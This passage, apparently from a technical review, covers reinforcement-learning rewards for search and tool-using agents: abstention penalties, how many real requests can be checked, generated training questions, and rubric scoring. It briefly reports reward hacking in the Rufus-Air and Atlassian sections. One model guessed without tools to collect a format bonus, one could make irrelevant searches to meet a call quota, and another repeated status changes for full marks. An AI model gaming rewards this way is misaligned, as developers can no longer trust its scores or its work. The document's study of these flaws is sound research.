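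The same rule changes which rollouts GRPO reinforces. Suppose one of five rollouts is correct, three are wrong and one says "I don't know". With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, the rollout that abstained gets an advantage of −0.5, the same as the wrong ones. If wrong answers instead get a reward of −1 and abstaining still gets 0, the mean reward is −0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.8. The correct rollout then gets an advantage of 1.75, the wrong ones get −0.75 and the one that abstained gets +0.5. Training now favors abstaining over answering wrongly, but still favors a correct answer most.

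A penalty can also make a model give up too early. If a model answers only 5% of questions correctly at the start of training, a penalty of 1 gives the average guess a reward of −0.9. The model could get more reward by declining every question, but then it would never find the searches that lead to correct answers. *BAPO* tries to avoid this by rewarding "I don't know" only when the group of rollouts suggests that the question is beyond the model's ability. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) also trains search agents to treat abstention as a legitimate way to end a rollout.

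Some tests already penalise wrong answers. One is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the independent firm Artificial Analysis. It subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a correct one (a penalty of 1) and doesn't penalise a model for declining to answer. A model with equal numbers of right and wrong answers therefore scores 0. A model with more wrong answers than right ones scores below 0, which is worse than if it had declined every question.

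## Which real requests have a checkable answer

A penalty for wrong answers works only if a check can identify them. A rough estimate from usage records is that 10% to 40% of requests to general AI assistants have a short correct answer or a test that a program could run. Many of the others are partly checkable.

### What people ask for

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the collection of requests that most closely matches the agents described so far. It contains 24,069 conversations with models that had web search, gathered between March and May 2025 on a public website where two anonymous models answered each request and the user could vote for the better response. GPT-4.1 sorted the requests into nine categories. Only 19.3% were factual lookups, such as "Who invented lambda calculus?" The rest mostly asked for summaries, analysis, recommendations, explanations, instructions,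 creative writing or work on a text.

That share is approximate. GPT-4.1's labels agreed well with human labels when a match on either of two labels counted, but the researchers agreed less well with each other on a single main label. People who visit a site for comparing models may also ask different questions from people who simply need an answer.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) used automatic classifiers to categorize about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. According to a summary by Empirical Economics of AI, practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up 78% of messages. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts practical guidance at about 29%, including tutoring at about 10% of all messages. Information seeking grew from 14% to 24%, which leaves about a quarter of messages for writing.

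In companies, editing text is the largest single use. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 175,274 prompts to Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat from one week in February 2026, and almost a quarter asked for edits. About 10% were general information questions, and information inquiries of all kinds made up roughly a third. About one in three information-seeking requests concerned the user's own company, so no public dataset would contain the answer. The sample excludes educational institutions and data that Microsoft has to keep within the EU.

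Researchers also ask broad questions. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) collected 258,935 queries to Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, and had GPT-4.1 label 30,000 queries by intent. The most common intent was to explore a broad topic, as in "GLP-1 and diabetes", which contains no question. Some queries, such as "What are the four core concepts of Rotter's theory?", had a definite answer.

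By contrast, programming accounted for 58% of tokens in a marketplace where developers buy access to models, according to a study cited in *How are AI agents used?* (2026). Tests can often check such work, but programming's share of requests could be much lower, because a coding agent may use many tokens on one request.

### How many have a checkable answer?

These datasets categorize requests by what the user wants, and none measures whether the answers can be checked. Miroyan and colleagues give "How do I install Docker on Ubuntu?" as an example of a request for guidance, but a program could follow an answer's instructions on a clean machine and test whether Docker starts.

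Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) give the closest measure of how many real requests have a checkable answer in *Artificial Hivemind*. They had GPT-4o decide whether short English requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, allowed one valid response or several. It labelled 26,070 requests (about 75%) as open-ended and 8,817 (about 25%) as closed.

Whether a request is closed or open-ended doesn't determine whether its answer can be checked, though. The closed group includes a request for an email thanking someone called Kathy for her quick reply, which no string comparison could score. The open-ended group includes "Write a sentence where the last word is 'apple'", which one line of code could check.

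In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) rated verification directly, but for job tasks. They had a language model score 17,951 tasks from a US database of occupations on how well each suits reinforcement learning. For tasks that don't need a human body, the model scored eight aspects, and ease of verification had one of the two lowest scores.

An estimate for real requests therefore has to combine the usage categories with assumptions. The table gives a strict and a generous estimate for each source of requests.

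| Requests to | Strict assumption | Share | Generous assumption | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search Arena | Half of factual lookups have one stable answer | 10% | All lookups do, and a program can test a fifth of the other requests | 35% |
| ChatGPT | Half of information-seeking messages have one stable answer | 12% | All of them do, and so do all tutoring messages | 34% |
| M365 Copilot | Only general information questions have one | 10% | All information inquiry and programming requests are checkable | about 40% |
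| WildChat | Half of closed requests have one short answer | 13% | All closed requests do | 25% |

The halves and the fifth are guesses, and the sources count different things, such as messages or whole conversations. But even under the generous assumptions, about 60% of requests have no checkable answer. So the common claim that most real requests can't be checked is true of general assistants if it means checking the whole response, though it may well be false for a coding tool.

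### Why requests resist checking

Many requests have more acceptable answers than anyone could list. One of the WildChat requests asks for a metaphor about time, and a good new one wouldn't match anything on a stored list. Some of these requests can still be checked without a list, as the "apple" sentence can.

Answers are harder to check when the best one depends on the user's taste. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people compare the same pairs of responses, and the raters often disagreed. Model judges and reward models matched human ratings less well on responses that divided people. In Search Arena, experts agreed with the user's vote 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% for guessing. Miroyan and colleagues point out that only the user knows the intent behind a request.

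Other requests leave out facts about the user. *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) classifies "Should I move to New York?" as unanswerable because it gives no criteria. An agent could ask for some of the missing information, such as the user's salary or visa status. Search-R1's training can't teach an agent to ask, because its rollouts contain a search engine but no user.

Facts also change, so benchmark developers fix the date or the source. *DeepSearchQA* (2026) does this in all 900 of its prompts, with phrases such as "According to the 2020 Census". *VeriWeb* (2025) also requires units, exchange rates, time zones and rules for ties. These details make a question checkable, but few people would include them all in a real request.

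A long answer can be right in some places and wrong in others. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) scores such answers by having GPT-4.1 list relevant facts, called nuggets, from the request, the retrieved passages and the two responses. GPT-4.1 then judges whether each response supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all. An important fact that is missing from all of these sources will probably be missing from the list too.

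Omissions are hard to confirm even in a short document. *One note in three* (2026) examined medical notes written by three AI systems. Its review panel confirmed 32.2% of suspected dose errors but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. The paper attributes the difference to how easily each kind of error can be checked. A dose is a number that is either right or wrong, while confirming an omission requires judging what the note should have contained. It is also possible that more of the suspected omissions were false alarms. A more lenient review ranked the error categories in much the same order.

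Some answers can be checked only later. "Will Stock X crash next month?" will have a clear answer in a month. Career advice may take years to prove good or bad, and by then many other things will have affected the outcome. For some questions, such as whether there is life on Jupiter's moon Europa, nobody knows the answer, and the correct response is to explain that.

### Six requests, from a flight time to a market report

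These obstacles can affect one part of a response and leave another part easy to check, as six invented requests illustrate.

**"When does tomorrow's first direct flight from Lisbon to Vienna leave?"** A program can check the response with one lookup in the airline's timetable. The stored answer is valid for only a day, so a training question would need a fixed date and a saved copy of the timetable. The check would miss little, perhaps only that the flight is full.

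If a user asks an agent to fix a script that counts some customers twice, a program can check the corrected script's totals in seconds, but someone first has to prepare sample data with known totals. The test would miss any error that the sample data doesn't trigger, and it wouldn't show whether the next programmer could understand the code.

**"How many of our supplier contracts renew before June?"** This question has one correct answer, but perhaps nobody in the company has counted. An employee might need an afternoon to read the contracts and count, and after that, checking an agent's answer would take almost no time until a contract changed. An agent that missed two contracts and wrongly included two others would still pass a check of the number alone, because its total would be correct.

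If a user asks, **"Make this email sound friendlier,"** a program can easily confirm that the names, dates and amounts are still there. A model judge could compare the tone of two versions with one model call. Neither check would show how the recipient will react, which is what the user cares about.

Suppose a user asks an agent to "plan three days in Lisbon for two people for under €600," and the plan allows €280 for a hotel, €180 for food, €90 for tickets and €30 for trams. A program can easily add these up to €580 and confirm that the plan is within budget. It might need twenty lookups to check that the prices are real, that the museums are open and that the couple can get from one place to the next in time.

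Checks can rule out bad plans, but no lookup can establish that the trip has any charm. A plan with every meal in the food court next to the hotel could pass all the checks. If all the rollouts pass, they get the same reward, so GRPO has no signal for which plan is better. If the reward subtracts a point for each mistake, the agent can avoid mistakes by planning very little. Developers at Amap, a Chinese map service, rank travel plans against each other instead.

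Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index nevertheless ranks travel agents sixth among 894 occupations for suitability to reinforcement learning, with a score of 71.6 out of 100. That score is plausible if much of the job consists of handling fares and bookings, but it is little help in judging the quality of an itinerary.

**"Write a report on the German market for home batteries and tell us whether to enter it."** An analyst could compare every figure with its source. With 60 claims at three minutes each, that would take three hours. A model could do it faster but would make some mistakes. Either way, the check could miss that the report left out a competitor it should have mentioned, and it couldn't show whether the advice is good. The company might find that out in a few years, but only for the option it chose.

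*VEX-Bench* (2026) has a five-point scale for how checkable an article is, from pure opinion to text full of claims that evidence could disprove. The battery report would probably score 4 or 5, although its most important sentence, the recommendation, is the hardest to check. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a check covers what the reader needs most.

### No answer, no record or no affordable check

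People may call a request uncheckable because it has no single correct answer, because nobody has recorded the answer, or because checking a response takes too much time or money. Each problem has a different remedy.

Some requests have no single correct answer, such as making an email friendlier or planning a charming trip. A reference answer doesn't help with these, because the reward would penalise every other good response. Developers can instead compare responses or score them against a rubric, but these methods measure the judge's preferences or the rubric's criteria, which may differ from what the user wants.

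If the answer exists but nobody has recorded it, as with the supplier contracts, someone can work it out and store it. Developers can also start from a known fact and build a question around it. Both methods give an ordinary verifiable reward. For forecasts, developers can use past questions whose outcomes are now known, as long as the search tool returns only documents from before the outcome. None of this works for the question about life on Europa, where training can only reward the agent for recognising that the answer is unknown.

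If an answer exists but is expensive to check, developers need a cheaper check. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) separates problems that simple rules can grade from those where deciding whether two answers are equivalent takes reasoning. A model judge given the reference answer can grade the second kind. For a long report, developers can check a random sample of the claims, which saves money but makes the reward noisier.

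The time needed to check an answer matters far more in training than in ordinary use. An expert who spent ten minutes checking each of Search-R1's 256,000 rollouts would need about 42,700 hours, or more than 21 years of full-time work. With stored answers, someone has to do this work only once per question.

Building an automatic check can also be expensive. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink treat the cost of a training environment as fixed, so an environment pays off only for tasks that people perform often enough. A company with thousands of supplier contracts might pay for a program that verifies renewal dates, while a company with twelve would probably have someone read them.

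## Making checkable tasks from web pages, company documents and workflows

If too few real requests come with an answer that a program can check, developers can build tasks that do. The easiest way is to start with known facts and write a question that they answer. Someone who knows that Sonia Sotomayor wrote *My Beloved World* and that Barack Obama nominated her to the Supreme Court can take a minute to write the two-hop question "Which president nominated the author of *My Beloved World* to the Supreme Court?", while an agent has to find both facts to answer it. A language model can write the questions, so one collection of documents can yield thousands. Checking an agent's answer is still easy, but the result can be wrong if the model that wrote the question stored a wrong answer.

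### Working backwards from an answer

REDSearcher, a search agent from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu and two universities, was trained on questions built this way. The process starts from a Wikipedia page about a specific person, place or thing and follows links and database entries to build a graph of connected facts (*REDSearcher*, 2026). The developers pick one item in the graph as the answer, and a language model turns the facts around it into a question.

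The shape of the graph affects how hard the question is. In a chain like the Sotomayor question, each fact leads to the next. Another example asks for a 1990 gangster film in which the director's own daughter plays the main character's daughter. A search for gangster films from 1990 turns up *Goodfellas* and *Miller's Crossing* as well as *The Godfather Part III*, and the agent has to check director, actress and role together for each of them. The developers measure this coupling by the graph's treewidth, k, which is 1 for a chain, 2 for a simple loop and 3 for four items that are all linked to each other. They estimate that the work of solving a question grows with

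N × d^(k+1)

where N is the number of steps and d the number of plausible candidates at each step. With ten candidates per step, a loop is ten times as much work as a chain of the same length. The estimate fails if a single web page contains all the facts, so the developers also spread the facts over several documents. In some questions they replace a name with a clue that requires another tool, such as a city about two hours' drive west of a given place.

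Five filters then remove bad questions. The developers discard a question if a model can answer it without tools, if the answer doesn't appear in the first 50 results of a search for the question, or if the question contradicts the facts it came from. A strong agent then attempts each remaining question several times. The developers keep a question only if at least one attempt reaches the stored answer and none finds another plausible answer. The search-results filter presumably also removes some good questions, because a correct answer may be hard to find.

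Human annotators approved just over 85% of a sample of 500 questions and found flaws in the rest. *REDSearcher* warns that generated questions often have several valid answers or an inconsistent reference answer, which can severely distort an outcome reward. Before reinforcement learning, the developers therefore had another agent look up evidence for each question and check whether the question was valid. According to human reviewers, this cut the error rate by 90%.

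For early training experiments, the developers built a simulated search environment from Wikipedia and from search results they had saved while making the questions. It holds tens of millions of documents, including the evidence for every question and a lot of irrelevant text. They gave the pages invented web addresses so that the agent couldn't learn to favour anything that looked like Wikipedia. Searches there cost little, and the pages never change or go offline.

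The reward is 1 if a model judge finds that the final answer agrees with the reference, and 0 otherwise, so it ignores the quality of the agent's sources and of any explanation it gives. After the 30B model had been trained to imitate successful rollouts, reinforcement learning raised its average score on four tests from 47.4 to 51.3 and cut its tool calls by about a tenth. An earlier stage of training in reading, planning and tool use had added 4.6 points, slightly more than reinforcement learning did.

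### Rewarding research instead of guesses

An agent can also reach a stored answer without doing the research that the question was meant to require. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon dealt with this when training a 106B model. For the search stage, the seventh of eight, they took 36,614 questions from a public collection and removed about a quarter because the model could answer them without tools in at least one of eight attempts. From the rest, they kept only questions that the model solved one to three times in eight attempts with tools, which left about 2,200.

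A judge compares each final answer with the reference and scores it from 0 to 1. Lists and descriptions can get partial credit, so an agent that finds three of four names scores higher than one that finds none. Several other rules reduce what an agent gains from shortcuts.

| Rule | Shortcut it discourages |
|---|---|
| No positive reward without at least two successful tool calls | Answering from memory |
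| The reward shrinks with the share of malformed tool calls, by up to half | Sending careless calls until one happens to work |
| A penalty of 0.1 for using up the budget without an answer | Searching on and never committing to an answer |
| No bonus for a well-formed answer | Guessing without any search to collect the bonus |

The developers added the last rule because they had first rewarded the model for putting its answer in a box, and it learned to guess without using tools to get the bonus. A similar bonus did not cause this problem in the runs by Jayadas and colleagues, where it helped a much smaller model finish its rollouts.

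Rufus-Air's rule on malformed calls avoids a flaw in ToRL's penalty for failed code, which could give one wrong answer a higher reward than another because its code ran. Rufus-Air deducts a share of the reward, so a wrong answer gets 0 however many of its calls were malformed.

The two-call rule checks only that two calls ran, so a model that remembers the answer can make two irrelevant searches and still earn the full reward. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and examine rollouts for such cases.

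With partial credit, GRPO can magnify trivial differences in reward, as in the Sokoban example. If the judge gives one of 16 rollouts 0.1 and the others 0, dividing by the standard deviation gives that rollout an advantage of 3.75, the same as it would get for a fully correct answer. The judge doesn't always give the same answer the same score, so the 0.1 could be noise. The developers therefore subtracted the mean but didn't divide by the standard deviation, which makes the advantage about 0.09 for a score of 0.1 and 0.94 for a fully correct answer. In two runs that differed only in this respect, the version without the division scored higher in every comparison on held-out questions, with 55.8 to 64.8 against 49.7 to 58.7.

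The search stage raised the model's score from 34.2% to 37.2% on BrowseComp and from 48.6% to 54.0% on Seal-0, another set of difficult search questions. The score rose from 47.7% to 51.1% on a checked selection of expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The tests used a different search engine and a stronger judge than training did, so quirks of the training set-up can't explain the gains.

### KARL: questions from a company's documents

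Public question collections don't cover documents that only one company has. In March 2026, the data software company Databricks released KARL, an agent it built to search such documents. *KARL* (2026) also introduces KARLBench, six tests in which the agent's only tool is search over a fixed collection of documents.

| Test | Task | Average stored facts per answer |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Find the one thing that fits several clues | 1 |
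| TREC-Biogen | Write a report from biomedical abstracts | 7.1 |
| FinanceBench | Find or calculate a figure from long financial reports | 1 |
| QAMPARI | List everything that meets a condition | 14.7 |
| FreshStack | Solve a programming problem from technical documentation | 3.1 |
| PMBench | Gather facts from product managers' notes on customers | 10.5 |

KARL trained on generated questions modelled on BrowseComp-Plus and TREC-Biogen, and the developers kept the other four tests to measure transfer. An agent received a few examples, searched the documents for up to 50 or 60 steps, and then proposed a question and an answer based on what it found. For a report, the answer was a list of facts, the nuggets also used to score responses in Search Arena. The agent ran on GLM-4.5-Air, the same model the developers were about to train, so no stronger model had to supply the answers.

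The developers removed near copies of the test questions, had the model attempt each remaining question eight times, and dropped those it always or never solved. After the first round, 1,218 of the 13,882 proposed questions in the style of BrowseComp-Plus remained. In the second round, the improved model wrote and solved the questions, and many more were too easy.

The examples for the biomedical training questions came from TREC-Biogen's test set. Although the developers filtered out paraphrases, the training questions still share the test's topics and style. KARL's score on that test therefore probably overstates how well it would write biomedical reports in general.

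If a question has a single answer, the agent earns 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. The reward for a report depends on how many of the stored facts a judge finds in it, so a report that fully supports seven of ten facts and does not support the other three at all earns 0.7.

Instead of GRPO, the developers used a method that first generates a large batch of rollouts and then trains on it, which allowed them to reuse one batch for several training runs. In simplified form, training adjusts the policy π until, for every rollout y with reward r,

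β · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ≈ r − V

π_ref is the model that produced the rollouts, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to it. V is computed from the rewards of the group as β · ln(mean of exp(r/β)), which lies between the average reward and the best one. Rollouts that beat V become more probable and the others less so. The developers then replaced π_ref with the improved model, generated new rollouts and trained a second time.

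### When the reference is wrong

One generated question asked which of four companies had a first chief executive who was not a founder but was chosen by an early investor and chairman. The stored answer was Tesla, but seven of the eight attempts correctly answered Apple. Apple's investor Mike Markkula brought in Michael Scott, while Tesla's first chief executive was one of its founders. GRPO would have given the one attempt that answered Tesla an advantage of about 2.6, and each of the seven correct attempts about −0.4.

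Filtering by difficulty doesn't catch this, because a faulty question can have the same success rate as a hard one. A question with one success in eight attempts looks hard, and these filters are meant to keep hard questions. The Rufus-Air rule of one to three successes would have kept it too.

Another question had two defensible answers. It asked for the difference in Diamond Awards, given to albums with very high sales, between the artist with the most and the artist who broke the Beatles' record. Garth Brooks is both, so the literal answer is 0. The stored answer was 3, Brooks's nine minus the Beatles' six. The attempts split four to four. Training on this question would have taught the model to guess what the question writer meant.

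A long reference answer can contain a single error. One list of ten facts about two kinds of cancer drug wrongly claimed that one kind gives lasting results in a type of bowel tumour that generally resists it. An accurate report would omit that claim, so it could earn at most nine-tenths of the reward.

The developers caught all three errors by showing another model the question, the reference and the eight attempts. In the first round this model rejected 5.8% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions it examined. According to the main text of *KARL*, they applied this filter to both kinds of questions, but according to the appendix they used it only for the first round of BrowseComp-Plus questions. If the appendix is right, false facts like the one about bowel tumours could have stayed in the training data for reports. The developers did not test whether filtering improved the agent.

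Researchers disagree about how much harm such errors do. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports experiments that replaced correct references with the model's own most common wrong answer. Replacing up to 30% of the references barely changed results in most settings. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% on maths and science but did worse on graph problems at 50%, as did Llama models. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes the opposite position in its title. It also separates wrong references from faulty checkers, which need different fixes. A better judge would not have helped with the Tesla question, because the reference itself was wrong.

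*Rate or Fate?* (2026) separates errors into false positives, which reward a wrong answer, and false negatives, which withhold reward from a correct one. The Tesla question produces both. When a question has several valid answers but only one is stored, the result is false negatives, as with "singer" in Search-R1. The 30% tolerance comes from maths, science and graph problems, so it is a weak reason to leave errors in a search agent's training questions when a second model can remove some of them with little effort.

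### What KARL gained from two kinds of search

Besides KARL, the developers trained one model only on biomedical reports and another only on questions in the style of BrowseComp-Plus. Scores are percentages, and the last row averages the four tests that none of these models was trained for.

| Test | Before training | Reports only | BrowseComp-Plus only | Both (KARL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 44.7 | 42.2 | 59.6 | 58.5 |
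| TREC-Biogen | 66.0 | 85.0 | 68.0 | 80.2 |
| FinanceBench | 72.7 | 68.3 | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| QAMPARI | 45.9 | 50.8 | 44.1 | 47.8 |
| FreshStack | 52.9 | 56.7 | 51.6 | 55.2 |
| PMBench | 33.4 | 37.5 | 32.4 | 35.7 |
| Average of the last four | 51.2 | 53.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

A model trained on both kinds of questions learned most of what the two specialist models had learned separately. Neither specialist improved much on the other's test, and the one trained on reports got slightly worse at BrowseComp-Plus.

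The table gives only weak support to *KARL*'s claim that training on several kinds of search generalises substantially better than training on one. On the four new kinds of search, KARL averaged 53.7, only 0.4 points ahead of the model trained on reports alone. That model beat KARL on QAMPARI, FreshStack and PMBench, and KARL's lead in the average comes entirely from FinanceBench, which has 150 questions. The comparison isn't quite even, because the reports model had three rounds of training and KARL had two. Still, the kind of training question may matter as much as the number of kinds, since QAMPARI, FreshStack and PMBench all require collecting many facts, as writing a report does.

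KARL also improved much less on kinds of search it had not trained for. Its average score rose by 14 points on the two tests it had trained for and by 2.5 points on the other four.

Training expanded what the model could do on the tasks it practised. On biomedical reports, the specialist's best of two attempts scored higher than the untrained model's best of 16. Ordinary reinforcement learning had the opposite effect in the Sokoban experiments by Chen, Zhu and colleagues.

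KARL scored higher when it made several attempts at the same question and combined them into one answer. With three attempts it averaged 64.1 over the six tests, ahead of the 62.3 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored in a single attempt. With ten it reached 67.5, level with a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest other model in the comparison. Much of the total gain came from the extra attempts rather than from training. On PMBench, training added 2.3 points, while going from one attempt to ten added 12.1. When both models had 20 attempts, the untrained model trailed KARL by only 1.9 to 5.9 points, depending on the test.

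KARL's main advantage was therefore its cost. A single attempt cost less than 10 cents, and ten attempts cost about a third less and took 47% less time than one attempt by Opus 4.6. The time difference is harder to interpret because the developers ran KARL on their own machines, one request at a time, but relied on outside providers for the Claude models. KARL was also cheaper to run than the untrained model because it had learned to stop sooner. On BrowseComp-Plus questions for which every version found all the needed documents, the average number of searches fell from 91 to 32, while the share of correct answers rose from 53% to 71%.

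### Hard to verify, but scored against a reference

*Meet KARL*, Databricks' announcement, calls this kind of search "hard-to-verify" because it often has no single correct answer. Yet all six tests have stored references, and in two of them the reference is a single fact. The developers call the PMBench questions "easy to verify, but difficult to answer."

The tasks are hard to verify in the narrower sense that comparing strings isn't enough, because a judge has to match stored facts to whatever words the agent used. Someone still had to decide beforehand which facts count. KARL's reward is therefore a verifiable reward with a less exact check, much closer to Search-R1's exact match than to a judge without a reference.

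Scoring answers by stored facts measures little besides completeness. When asked what the coin engraver James B. Longacre designed, KARL listed 17 items, some as vague as "portrait engravings." The extra items did not lower its score. A false sentence or a page of padding in a biomedical report would not lower the score either, as long as the report included the stored facts.

The agent being trained also gets no credit for finding anything the question writer missed. Suppose another agent writes training questions about a company's supplier contracts and finds only 11 of the 14 that renew before June. If the task is to list them, the agent being trained gains nothing for finding the other three, and if the task is to count them, the correct answer of 14 is marked wrong. PMBench guarded against this by limiting some questions to one folder of notes, searching it exhaustively and checking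 every answer by hand. That worked for 57 questions, but generating questions is meant to save this kind of labour.

### Checking the calls an agent makes

Many office tasks end in an action, such as creating a ticket or updating a page. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (Vissa, Mane and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to use Atlassian's Jira, which tracks work, and Confluence, which holds internal pages. The researchers, who work for a different company, Centific, wrote imitations of the two programs that accept the same kinds of commands and return the same kinds of data. They never connected the models to a live system.

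One task is to create a page with a given title, under page 789, in the payments team's space. The checker compares the arguments in the model's calls with stored values and uses no judge. It adds a small amount to the score for each correct argument, such as the title or the parent page. It adds more if the model looked up the parent page before creating the new one, and it subtracts for missing, duplicate or invented calls. The total score is always between 0 and 1.

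Training raised a 4B model's score from 0.35 to 1.00 on creating pages, from 0.68 to 1.00 on creating sub-tasks, from 0.52 to 0.95 on labelling pages, and from 0.92 to 1.00 on tasks that involved both programs. Each scenario had only 6 to 12 prompts, and there was no separate test set, so although the model learned these tasks, we can't tell from these scores whether it could handle a new title or an unfamiliar project.

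In a fifth scenario, changing a ticket's status, the reward was faulty. It gave 0.25 for every tool call up to a maximum of 1, so the model already had a perfect score before training. In one rollout, the model changed the status nine times and still got full marks. Vissa and colleagues report the fault and leave the scenario out of their main results.

A checker that inspects the order of calls can also penalise correct work. When the task is to create a sub-task, correct arguments earn at most 0.50, and most of the rest comes from following the expected sequence. An agent that created exactly the right sub-task in one call would earn at most about 0.7, if the bonuses are within the range the researchers give. In the scenario that combines both programs, an agent can skip the preliminary lookups without losing points, because correct arguments and the bonus for completing both parts already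 add up to 1.05, which the checker caps at 1.

The alternative is to check the end result, as RAGEN's environments do. In another stage of Rufus-Air, each task comes with a simulated service and a database. If the task is to make a playlist of an artist's most popular songs, a program inspects the database at the end, whatever steps the agent took. The Atlassian imitations also keep track of which pages and tickets exist, so the researchers could have done the same. But a check of the final state can't reward caution. An agent that creates a page without looking up the parent will usually pass in a simulation, though on a live system it may one day put the page in the wrong place. Scoring the sequence makes sense where the procedure is part of the job, such as getting approval before a payment, but elsewhere it mostly teaches the agent one developer's habits.

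Labelling pages is a different problem because two sensible people could label the same page differently. The researchers made the task checkable by storing one set of labels for each page, so a good label outside that set gets no reward.

The researchers also adjusted every reward by hand after trial runs in which the model failed to learn, stopped improving too early or exploited the reward. They consider this manual work the main obstacle to covering the hundreds of commands that Atlassian's programs accept. They suggest generating the checks for individual arguments from the programs' technical specifications, which already list the required fields and their types. Someone would still have to decide which sequences deserve a bonus.

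### Do the gains carry over to real requests?

The main objection to constructed tasks is that they may not resemble what people ask for. Developers write questions that describe a film through a loop of disguised clues because such questions are hard to search for and easy to score, but people looking for a film don't usually describe it that way. Only about a fifth of the requests in Search Arena were factual lookups of any kind.

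Built tasks also differ from real requests in that nearly all of them can be solved. REDSearcher, Rufus-Air and KARL all keep a question only if some attempt has already reached the stored answer. A company's documents may not contain what an employee is looking for, and an agent trained on these questions is never rewarded for finding that out. KARL's behaviour may reflect this. In one attempt at a question with five clues, it answered after only seven steps without confirming the last clue, while the untrained model kept trying to verify all five until it ran out of steps. KARL also gave up early more often than the untrained model, in one case when it already had all the sports statistics it needed, apparently because no document stated the calculated result.

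The evidence is best for transfer to new tools and document collections. Rufus-Air improved with an unfamiliar search engine. In *Harness-1*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 20B agent by reinforcement learning on questions about US company filings. Over eight tests, including patents, web pages and multi-hop questions, it selected 73% of the relevant documents on average, compared with 62% for the next best open model. On HotpotQA, which is very different from company filings, it selected 84%. Reinforcement learning doesn't explain all of this performance, however, because the agent had first imitated rollouts by the much stronger GPT-5.4, and it works inside a program that keeps track of the documents and claims it has already checked. All eight tests are also benchmarks with known relevant documents.

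PMBench comes closest to real work because its questions are based on what product managers ask and its documents are notes they wrote over about two years. KARL's 2.3-point gain there is equivalent to little more than one extra complete answer across 57 questions. Databricks also says that people in internal tests got better and more comprehensive responses from KARL than from the company's existing products and the latest frontier models. It gives no figures, and the claim appears in an announcement that also advertises the training service.

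During imitation and outcome-reward training, Rufus-Air's final responses grew longer without becoming correspondingly more useful, a problem that search benchmarks don't measure. Training therefore ended with a stage that replaced reference answers with a reward model and a length penalty. That stage raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing test from 38.6% to 53.0%.

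## DR Tulu: scoring research reports with rubrics that change during training

An agent trained to give short answers may write worse reports than a model without that training. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) tested several search agents on four benchmarks that ask for long answers. SQAv2 asks for summaries of scientific literature, ResearchQA covers research questions from 75 academic fields, HealthBench contains health conversations, and DeepResearchBench asks for reports on general topics. Search-R1, a 7B model trained to give short answers, averaged 14.9 out of 100, while Qwen3-8B, with no further training and only the results of a single search, averaged 36.5. Other short-answer agents did better, including Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30B agent from Alibaba, which averaged 50.0.

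### Does short-answer training carry over to reports?

Search-R1's training may not be the only cause of its low score, since it is built on Qwen2.5, which is older than Qwen3. The short-answer agents and Qwen3-8B all gave no citations, which count for half of the SQAv2 score, so missing citations can't explain why Search-R1 scored lower than Qwen3-8B. Search-R1's reports left out most of the content required by the SQAv2 criteria, with a coverage score of 9.7 compared with 69.2 for Qwen3-8B.

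Short answers are part of the problem. WebThinker-32B, another search agent, wrote 92 words per answer on SQAv2. With a fixed procedure for writing reports, it wrote about 4,400 words, and its average score over the four benchmarks rose from 28.9 to 50.2.

The size of the gap also depends on the test setup. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave every model the same search tool over a saved collection of documents. With this setup, Search-R1 scored 63.1 on ResearchQA and 33.6 on DeepResearchBench, compared with the 27.9 and 9.5 that Shao and colleagues had measured. An untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.5 and 30.7, so the short-answer training made little difference in this test.

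In the best-controlled experiment, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to imitate different sets of example rollouts. Leaving out the long-answer examples lowered scores substantially on all the long-answer benchmarks, while leaving out the short-answer ones barely changed them. The experiment used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but it compared models trained from the same base model. Short-answer training doesn't seem to teach a model to write reports, though it is less clear that it does any damage.

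### A reward with several criteria

A model judge can check a report against a rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a verifiable reward as the simplest possible rubric, with a single criterion that the answer must match the reference. A longer rubric can combine facts the report should contain with qualities such as a clear comparison. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone.

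For a question x and a report y, DR Tulu's rubric score is

S(x, y) = Σ w_k · J(r_k, y) / Σ (the positive w_k)

Here r_k is a criterion, w_k is its weight, and J is the judge's score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for that criterion. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so a score of 1 means the report has that fault.

Suppose the rubric for the report on German home batteries has three criteria. Comparing the main competitors has a weight of 3, explaining how subsidies affect demand has a weight of 2, and copying long passages from sources has a weight of −1. A report compares the competitors well, half explains the subsidies and copies several passages. Its score is

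(3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.6

Without the copying, it would score 0.8. KARL's reward for reports also counted items on a list, but that list came from a stored answer. Nobody has written an answer to a request like this one, so the criteria have to come from somewhere else.

### Writing new criteria during training

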